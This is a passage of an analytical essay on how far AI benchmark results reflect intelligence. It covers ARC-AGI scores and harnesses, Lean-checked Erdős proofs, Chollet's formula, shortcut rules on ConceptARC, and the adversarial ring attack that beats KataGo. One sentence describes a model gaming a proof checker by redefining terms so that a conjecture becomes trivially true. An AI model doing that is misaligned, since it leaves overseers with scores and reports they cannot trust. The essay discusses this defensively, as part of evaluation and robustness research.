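McDermott's question about grandmasters applies to o3 as well. The 43 million words that Ord counted are a record of much of o3's processing, but we can infer almost nothing about what his child's brain was doing from the child's four minutes. The EA Forum reader was right that nobody knows how much computation a person uses, but we can at least put rough limits on it.

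Joe Carlsmith estimated the brain's computation in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. On average, a signal crosses each synapse between once every ten seconds and once a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to imitate each crossing. Multiplying these figures gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match what the brain can do.

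OpenAI has not published o3's size, so the estimate is based on a guess that 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are active for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, a model does two operations per active parameter per token. At that rate, o3 would have done about 1.1 × 10^19 operations per puzzle in its expensive setting, which used 57 million tokens per puzzle, and about 6.7 × 10^16 in the six-sample setting, which used 335,000.

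| Assumed brain operations per second | Person's total in four minutes | o3 with 1,024 samples, relative to the person | o3 with six samples, relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^15 | about 5,000 times as many | about 28 times as many |
| 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^17 | about 48 times as many | about a quarter as many |
| 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^19 | about half as many | about 0.3% as many |

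The range is too wide for the table to show whether o3 or a person used more operations. It does show that a large gap in dollars need not mean an equally large gap in operations. On ARC Prize's latest estimate, the expensive setting cost about 900 times a person's fee, but on Carlsmith's middle figure it used only about 48 times as many operations. The six-sample setting, which produced most of o3's improvement, may well have used fewer operations than a person does.

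Several of the assumptions could shift these ratios a good deal. Every ratio would be ten times higher if o3 had a trillion active parameters, and eight times higher using the ARC Prize Foundation's average of 30 seconds per person instead of the child's four minutes. The table also counts the whole brain's computation, though much of the brain is busy with breathing, balance and other tasks. Counting only the part used for the puzzle would raise the ratios further. Carlsmith was also estimating how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does, which is different from counting how much the brain actually performs.

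A more basic limit of the comparison is that it counts operations, while brute force is about how many candidates a solver tries. A brain might use 10^17 operations to find and check three promising rules, while a program uses the same number to try a billion bad ones. The brain comparison is therefore a good answer to people who think o3's bill alone shows that it was not reasoning. It doesn't answer the objection that o3 was searching where a person would understand, because that depends on what the operations were for.

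### When the answer is what people want

Most test answers, such as the solution to an ARC puzzle, are useful only as evidence about the solver. But people want mathematical proofs for their own sake. If every step is valid, the theorem is true, whether the proof came from sudden insight or after a million failed attempts. djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post, that a theorem stays proven once somebody has proved it.

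Until recently, mathematicians had to check proofs by reading them. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs as code, so software can check every step. Users can therefore accept a proof from a source they have no reason to trust, which removes the practical reason to care how the proof was found.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures that he considered the hardest and most interesting. He picked only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, turned them into a benchmark for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, 72 hours of working time and a budget of $300.

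The checking had to withstand cheating, such as a model redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true. The checker therefore verifies that the statement and every definition behind it match a trusted copy, and it replays the whole proof from scratch on a separate system. Users still have to trust Lean's core, the checker and its sandbox, and to trust that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

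Five models took the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet on sale, solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom thought might be modest for an important open problem. (Epoch AI had at first charged Astra's work at about half its real price, so the failed attempts had in fact spent $545 to $572 each and still found nothing.)

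Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports these results separately from the benchmark score because the number of attempts and the set-up varied by problem.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
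| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n if n is large enough.

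All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Despite this expense, the pattern of successes does not look like brute force. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, and Bloom's first impression was that its solutions to each contained three distinct arguments. It made 172 complete attempts in total on 56 of the problems it never solved, so its average chance of success on those was probably below 2% per attempt. It tended to solve a problem reliably or not at all, and most of the money went on problems where repeated attempts all failed. Larger budgets did help a little, since four of the successful attempts cost more than $300.

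People and machines have solved more of the problems since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running record, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Those proofs are as good as any others, but they came from outside Epoch AI's protocol, so they don't count towards any model's score.

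A proof establishes a theorem, but to judge the system that found it, one also needs to know how many problems it failed on, what it cost to run and how much help it had. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." A list of open problems also leaves out everything that people have already solved, so any success on it beats the human record by construction. For that reason, djbinder's description of AI systems as "superhuman" at solving open problems needs careful reading.

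In the most famous recent case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its library of mathematics, certified that both the formal statement and the proof were correct.

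Alpöge said that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. Ord calculated that o3, in its expensive setting, wrote about 140,000 pages for a single coloured-grid puzzle. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Alpöge's may leave out much of Claude's discarded reasoning. Still, it would be odd to think that the page count made the proof a lesser achievement or the theorem any less true.

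The proof is harder to interpret as a measure of Claude's own ability. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, before Claude supplied key steps. He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. Mathematicians have wanted to know both whether the hypothesis is true and why, but a proof checker's certificate shows only that it is true.

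## The case that the method matters

Proofs aside, people mostly want a test score to predict how a system will handle tasks that were not on the test. To make that prediction, they need some idea of how the system got the score.

Suppose that two pupils get full marks in a history exam, one having learned the subject and the other having memorised a stolen answer key. A teacher who knew this would expect the first to do well next term and the second to fail. Machines with equal scores can differ in the same way. A score shows that a system could do the tasks tested, but predicting how it will do on other tasks requires an assumption about how it achieved that score.

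Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, goes further and argues that we can learn nothing about the cause of success from success itself. General intelligence would produce right answers, but right answers don't prove that general intelligence produced them, just as you can't tell from an empty cookie jar who took the cookies. He is right that the deduction is invalid, but evidence can be useful without being proof. Suppose a teacher thinks that one pupil in ten has seen the answer key, and that full marks go to all of those pupils and to one in five of the others. Out of 100 pupils, 10 cheats and 18 honest pupils would get full marks, so a perfect score raises the chance that a pupil cheated from 10% to 36%. A new test that nobody could have seen would then separate most of the cheats from the rest. Results can distinguish between methods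 if the methods would perform differently on the test.

Roitblat gives a better example, an old puzzle in which 31 dominoes must cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners, which are always the same colour, are removed. A computer could try the possible arrangements and find that none works (a complete board has over 12 million). A person might notice that every domino covers one square of each colour, while the remaining squares include 32 of one colour and 30 of the other, so the task is impossible. Both get the right answer, but the person can now give the same answer for a 100-by-100 board, where the computer would have to start a new search far too large to finish.

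### Skill and intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the paper that introduced ARC, addresses this problem by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, as distinct from how well it does a task. We can safely infer a person's intelligence from their skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game and a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things. With a chess program, the designers may have done the learning. Chollet thought such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof, which is close to Block's view of his lookup table.

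Chollet described two ways to "buy" skill without making a system better at learning. Programmers can put in knowledge of the task by hand or supply enormous amounts of training data. He imagined a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move, and responds to any new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With enough recorded play, this program could master any game, but it could only handle situations very similar to those it had stored.

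His real example was OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet did not object to how a system gained its skill when the task itself was the goal. For someone who just wants a machine that plays chess, only the quality of its play matters. He objected to treating victories in games as progress towards machines that could handle unexpected situations.

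### Chollet's formula

Chollet used algorithmic complexity to measure how much a system already knows about a task. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s given r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given r as input. If r contains all the information in s, H(s given r) is close to zero.

For a system that has to reach a sufficient level of skill, the formula is:

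Intelligence = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × sum over curricula C of ( P_C × GD / (P + E) ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | a task within the chosen scope, such as the tasks people can learn |
| θ | the level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω | the value we place on solving it |
| C | a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice and feedback; the sum includes only those after which the system solves the task |
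| P_C | the probability of that curriculum |
| GD | generalisation difficulty: H(solution given the starting system and the practice solution) / H(solution) |
| P | priors: [H(solution) − H(solution given the starting system)] / H(solution) |
| E | experience: the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives at each step of practice, added up and divided by H(solution) |

The "solution" is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and the "practice solution" is the shortest program that would have done best during practice. GD is therefore the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the practice solution supplies. If practice already covers the whole test, GD is zero and so is the score.

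Two hypothetical learners each start with 100 bits of a game's 1,000-bit solution, and both always become good enough at the game.

Learner A practises on 30 levels and learns the missing 900 bits the first time it sees them. The test is unlike the practice, so A's starting knowledge and practice solution would together still lack 600 bits. The practice solution contains only what the 30 levels strictly required, so a good learner has to remember more than that. Learner B practises on two million levels that cover nearly everything in the test, so its starting knowledge and practice solution would together lack only 30 bits. But B learns slowly and has to see the same information repeatedly, which brings its experience to 2,900 bits.

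| | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Learner B | 0.03 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.01 |

A and B play equally well, but A's score is 60 times as high. A factor of three comes from B's slow learning, and the other factor of 20 comes from practice that left B almost nothing to work out for itself. Knowledge put in by hand lowers the score in a similar way. If programmers gave a learner 900 of the 1,000 bits, it would have at most 100 left to work out, and it could not score above about 0.1.

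Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and Chollet admitted that fully measuring prior knowledge would usually be impractical. He therefore designed ARC to hold priors and experience roughly fixed, by relying on notions that small children have and giving a few examples of each new rule.

### The formula leaves out computation

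Priors and experience both lower a system's score in this formula, but computation doesn't appear in it. H measures a program's length, not its running time. A learner would get the same score whether it thought about each example for a second or a thousand years. In principle, a system that used brute force to try every possible program, and sensibly weighed those that fit the examples, would need very little practice, so it could score extremely well.

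Chollet listed computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that the formula could include, but he kept to information because he thought it the most useful for research at the time. He didn't say how much weight an added term should have. Someone would have to decide how many hours of computation are as bad as one extra bit of experience, because the rest of the formula doesn't determine this.

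So there are two objections to a result like o3's, and an argument for one does nothing to support the other.

The data objection is that a system had seen so much material like the test that passing it took little generalisation. This applies to the December version of o3, which had trained on 300 public ARC puzzles, and would apply equally if solving each puzzle had cost a cent. Chollet's formula directly supports the objection.

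Training on similar puzzles can also go much further. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model repeatedly invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, until millions of examples covered the range of likely puzzles. The Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, which is widely available on the web, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on that training.

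The compute objection is that a system did too much computation during the test. This objection needs a separate defence because the EA Forum reader has a strong reply to it, that heavy spending doesn't make an ability less general. Chollet's own formula wouldn't lower the score of a system that needed a week of computation to solve an unfamiliar problem.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the opposite view. It plots each score against its cost, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Ordinary speech gives this some support, since we wouldn't call a pupil clever for spending a week on a sum that should take thirty seconds. But we can't predict what a system will fail at from a definition. For the compute objection to predict anything, it needs an added empirical claim, such as the LessWrong commenter's claim that heavy computation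 is a sign of search that works only where answers are easy to check.

The two objections can overlap, because the puzzle-inventing loop uses computation to produce training data, but they need different evidence. Assessing the data objection requires knowing what a system was trained on, which is very hard to infer from the cost of running it.

### A test that counts moves

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a benchmark whose score takes efficiency into account. *ARC-AGI-3* describes each task in the benchmark as a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo an action and sometimes click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win and has to find out by trying things. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

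Blind trial and error makes almost no progress in these games. The designers ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and they required that these programs fail to beat any level after the introductory ones. Ten members of the public also tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player took compared with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the testers who completed it. The ratio is then squared:

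Level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring is severe for a player that needs to explore, since taking twice as many actions as people loses three quarters of the credit and taking ten times as many leaves 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game. A system that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions gets 25%, while one that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck gets 6/15, or 40%.

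The Foundation describes action efficiency as one number that covers data, time, computation and risk. It covers data and risk fairly well, since every action gives the system experience and risks a loss. It doesn't cover computation, because the rules don't count reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model. A system could simulate a million sequences of moves before making a move, and only that move would count. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests a version of the data objection, since it penalises brute force in the game but not in the model's computation.

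### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same set of non-public games. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

OpenAI had already criticised the harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official version discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only brief notes and a record of its moves. When the record grew too long, the oldest part was dropped. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, therefore had to work out the game almost from scratch after each action. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise long histories instead of losing the oldest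 parts, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

ARC Prize now reports both arrangements. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own system for keeping reasoning and compressing long histories. Astra's results at each setting for how much it reasons were as follows:

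| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The best score in the Standard harness came from the cheapest run, whereas in 2024 o3 cost much more to run when it scored higher. This is probably because a confused model makes many useless moves, each of which adds token costs, so thinking properly at the start saves money later.

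The 37-point gap between the best scores is harder to interpret. The Foundation originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because people can put their own intelligence into them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built around a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The added skill came from human knowledge built into the harness, much as Chollet had described.

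His argument doesn't transfer easily to the Provider Adapter, which handles memory in a general way and was used on games outside the public set. The adapter also seems the fairer basis for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI ought to manage with it. Neither score measures the model alone, because a model can't play without a harness, but it's certainly wrong to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake.

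Whether Astra's 62.7% is "human-level" also depends on which people it is compared with. People can solve all of the games in the sense that at least two out of ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI estimates from the testers' records that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, and Astra's scores are for a harder set, but 62.7% may well be better than a typical person would score.

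It is very hard to describe Astra's play as trying options blindly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games, but it found that the newest models tend to flounder until they grasp how a game works and then play about as efficiently as people do. Astra also wrote itself compact notes on where the objects were, what each control did, and which moves to make next.

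People still cost much less. That run cost about $315 for each of the set's 55 games, while testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished. Astra was about twice as efficient as people in actions but cost roughly 20 times as much. If efficiency is part of intelligence, people have to specify which resource they mean, because Astra was more efficient in actions and less efficient in money.

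The result also leaves much of the data objection unanswered. The count of actions starts when the game does, so it excludes any practice a model had on similar games in training. The Foundation guards against this by making the private games unlike the public ones. That helps, but a developer could still invent thousands of varied games of the same general type to train on. In a separate trial where Astra could run code, it also wrote its own search programs, including one for a maze with guards. A search inside such a program uses no actions, however long it takes.

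In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but didn't claim that Astra was AGI, since the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on a small technology news site, reports that in the autumn GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, again with a provider adapter, and that a team called Tufa Labs won the separate competition with 72.56%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* gives the competition's limits as one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. The compute objection hardly applies to a system that scores 72.56% under those limits. But competitors build their systems specifically for this test, so the objection that skill comes from preparation for it is stronger against the small system than against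 the large one.

### Breadth, or cleverness, instead of intelligence

Some critics would settle the argument by dropping the word "intelligence". Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that intelligence has no stable definition and that tests of it predict little. They compared models' ARC scores with the same models' results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Models with higher ARC scores often didn't perform better. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a good test of reasoning might rank models differently from how LMArena voters do.

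They propose measuring generality, which they define as a model's average performance over tasks drawn from the whole range that matters. They compare believing in intelligence to an engineer believing that some "athletic intelligence" lies behind handball, badminton and polo, when a robot's designer could simply aim for good play in all three. Chollet had used sport to argue nearly the opposite, that "fitness" is a useful idea because people who run well also tend to swim and jump well, even though nobody can reduce it to one thing. The disagreement is partly empirical, since a theory needs a hidden general ability only if success on some tasks predicts success on others.

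Testing for generality appeals to people who judge by results, because it does not depend on method or computation and would immediately rule out a narrow machine like Deep Blue. Dhar and colleagues also offer a proof that testing on n tasks tightens the guarantee about further tasks by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks give a guarantee ten times as tight as one. But this holds only if the further tasks come from the same range as the tested ones. The pupil with the answer key fails on further tasks for this reason, and so would a model that had trained on all 100.

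Their more detailed measure also has a problem. It arranges tasks by difficulty and rates a model as more general if its successes are bunched together on that scale. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is about 30 times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. The number might show how predictable a model's failures are, but it is useful as a measure of capability only when reported with the average.

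Terence Tao took a position between the two camps in a December 2025 Mastodon post, *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI is within reach*. He suggested that current tools were acquiring "artificial general cleverness", the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might include chance, brute-force computation or tricks from the training data. He thought this ability was valuable but did not count it as intelligence.

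Tao added that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but are much more separate in AI tools. This is Chollet's point about chess players, applied to systems that can do far more than play chess. Tao can therefore accept that the results are real and broad without making the usual inference that the systems are intelligent. Astra's economical play, nine months later, is some evidence against the view that these tools rely on ad hoc tricks, though Tao's doubt concerned much more than games.

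Tao also thinks that clever but unreliable methods can do well when strict tests filter out their mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*. Proof checkers already filter out mistakes for mathematicians, but a system's filtered successes are poor evidence of how good its advice is on questions where nobody can check the answer.

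## Whether performance bought with computation carries over to other work

Tao's point about filtered successes suggests one way a good score can mislead. A system that tries many answers and keeps whatever passes a check will struggle with work that has no check. But a system may also score well on one test and poorly elsewhere because it practised on very similar tasks, or because lenient marking inflated its score. Both can mislead just as badly about a system that uses very little computation, so poor results elsewhere don't prove that brute force doesn't generalise, although people often treat them as proof.

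### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder second version of its puzzles, in March 2025. The format is the same, but a puzzle can combine several rules, require them in a particular order, or use shapes as symbols. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the designers tried the puzzles on over 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve them all. A puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds on average, ten times as long as in the first version.

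The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The simplest explanation for the drop is that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are much harder, as the human times suggest, and a lower score on harder puzzles does not by itself show a failure to transfer. None of the three causes explains the drop well. At $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, o3 was not using much computation. OpenAI had not trained this model directly on ARC puzzles, though ARC Prize thinks its training data probably included some from the web. The marking was also strict, since an answer counts only if every cell is right.

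Later systems closed most of the gap. ARC Prize (2025) lists the results from the end of that year, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the July figure, and Faisal gives the last one.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| End of 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
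| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| End of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added refinement | 54% | about $30 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | – |

The competition entries ran on a separate hidden set of puzzles, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the others. The best score overall rose from 84.6% in February 2026 to 95.0% by September.

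On a favourable reading, o3's result marked the start of a real ability, which then grew. Opus 4.5 scored 13 times as high as o3 for slightly less money per puzzle, so the gain did not come from spending more at inference. Extra spending could still raise scores, however. The start-up Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that proposes an answer, checks it and revises it, which raised its score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to about $30. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the first two versions of the test detected the arrival of reasoning models, which went on to make coding agents useful. If so, o3's score predicted something outside the test. But this is the test designers' own account, written afterwards, and it rests on one case.

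On a sceptical reading, the models had just practised this kind of puzzle more. One sign of this is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour names without being given them, though ARC Prize can't say how much such familiarity helps. NVARC's win suggests how much practice can do with very little inference compute. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, describes how the team generated more than 100,000 new puzzles by mixing concepts. A small model trained on such puzzles scored eight times as high as o3 at less than a tenth of the cost.

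One way to test the two readings is to change the format again. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both sets of puzzles, at a negligible cost, but only 7.8% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap came from the harness. Some of it may also have come from the model mistaking new games for ones it knew, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found earlier models doing. Scores on the games also rose quickly, and by September ARC Prize had measured 62.7% for Astra on the same harness.

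Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of puzzle games, it only tied with two other models, and its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on data of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

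Both readings are probably partly right. The difficulty of the new puzzles explains most of the collapse in o3's score, and practice explains some of the later recovery, but heavy inference compute explains very little of either.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell wanted to know whether o3 had grasped the concepts in the puzzles or had found the answers some other way. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, tested this by asking models to explain their answers. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 test grids built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Its puzzles are meant to be easier than those in ARC.

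Three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, had to produce the answer grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. When four people independently sorted the same 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of coloured cells and has to output the colour in the middle. The models receive each colour as a digit. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer because the middle colour's digit happened to be the second smallest of them, but the rule would fail if the colours changed.

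With text input and medium effort, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. When it could also run Python code, it got 75.6% right, and about 27% of those right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. Beger and colleagues report a figure of about 7% for people, which is slightly too low because nearly a fifth of people's rules were too unclear to classify. Leaving those out gives about 9%, a third of o3's rate. A larger problem is that people saw pictures while the models saw digits. People given digits might use number tricks too, but nobody has tested this.

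The study also ran o3 at two levels of effort, so we can ask whether more computation pushes a model towards shortcuts. Multiplying its accuracy by the share of right answers with each kind of rule gives the following percentages of all 480 grids:

| o3 setting, text input | Right answers | With the intended rule | With another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68.3% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| Medium effort | 77.1% | 52.7% | 24.4% |
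| Low effort, with Python | 67.9% | 45.8% | 22.1% |
| Medium effort, with Python | 75.6% | 55.0% | 20.6% |

Without Python, most of the gain from extra effort came from answers with an unintended or wrong rule, whereas with Python all of it came from answers with the intended rule. Each setting had only one run, and when the researchers repeated part of the experiment, o3 gave the same kind of rule for a puzzle in all three runs only a little over half the time. These results are therefore not good evidence that more computation makes o3 rely on shortcuts, though medium effort uses far less computation than the 1,024 samples of the December 2024 run.

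Weak grading is a better explanation. Checking only the grid is a poor way to test whether the solver has the concept. It can also underestimate what a model understands. When the models saw images instead of digits, o3 produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time, even with Python, but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time, so it often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer.

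Since so many of the shortcuts used digits, Beger and colleagues tried replacing each digit with a punctuation mark or other symbol, which leaves the puzzles themselves unchanged. GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They take this as a sign that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the usual encoding. It may well have, but training text of any kind contains far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation, so some drop would be likely even without ARC training. GPT-5.2 also kept about four fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and two thirds on ARC-AGI-2, so familiarity with the format helped but can't account for most of its performance.

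*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up, adds 1,600 newly generated puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each has ten test grids instead of three, so a wrong rule is much less likely to pass by luck. The best of the open models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

The lower figure sounds worse than it is, partly because careless slips reduce it sharply. A model that knew every rule but got one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right on only 35% of puzzles. The models also clearly had a dependable rule for some puzzles, because a model with 63.5% accuracy would get all ten grids right only about 1% of the time if its right answers fell at random. Two networks that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch on puzzles from their generator got an average of 17.6% and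 7.4% of grids right, far behind the best general models, so practice on the right kind of puzzle was not enough by itself, at least for those networks.

### Go programs and the ring trick

The rules of Go decide who has won, so nobody can blame a Go program's failures on lenient marking. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any person. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and its users measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

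*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, describes a program they trained solely to beat KataGo. It won with a trap rather than by playing good Go. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect in time. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

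The attack could still win when KataGo's search was increased to ten million visits per move. This counts against the view that enough search amounts to understanding, but it doesn't show that search caused the problem. KataGo evaluated ring-shaped groups incorrectly, and its search relied on those evaluations. The most likely cause is that KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and games between two copies of a strong program would rarely produce such groups.

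KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that attacker to the training data. The researchers retrained their attacker again, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which used 65,536 visits per move. The new attack made a bigger, more oblong ring.

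These win rates are lower than those of the original attack, so the repairs helped. The drop from 65% to 56% can't be divided between better training and 16 times as much search, because both changed at once. After each repair, KataGo handled the rings in its training data better than the next ring it faced. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can usually see that a longer one is too, and the researchers describe all these positions as easy for a human to play correctly.

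Facing an attacker who studies a program's weaknesses is a very severe test of whether its performance transfers. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents is an excellent guide to its results against other ordinary opponents, but a bad guide when somebody is looking for positions in which it fails, as a fraudster or hacker would.

### Code that passes its tests

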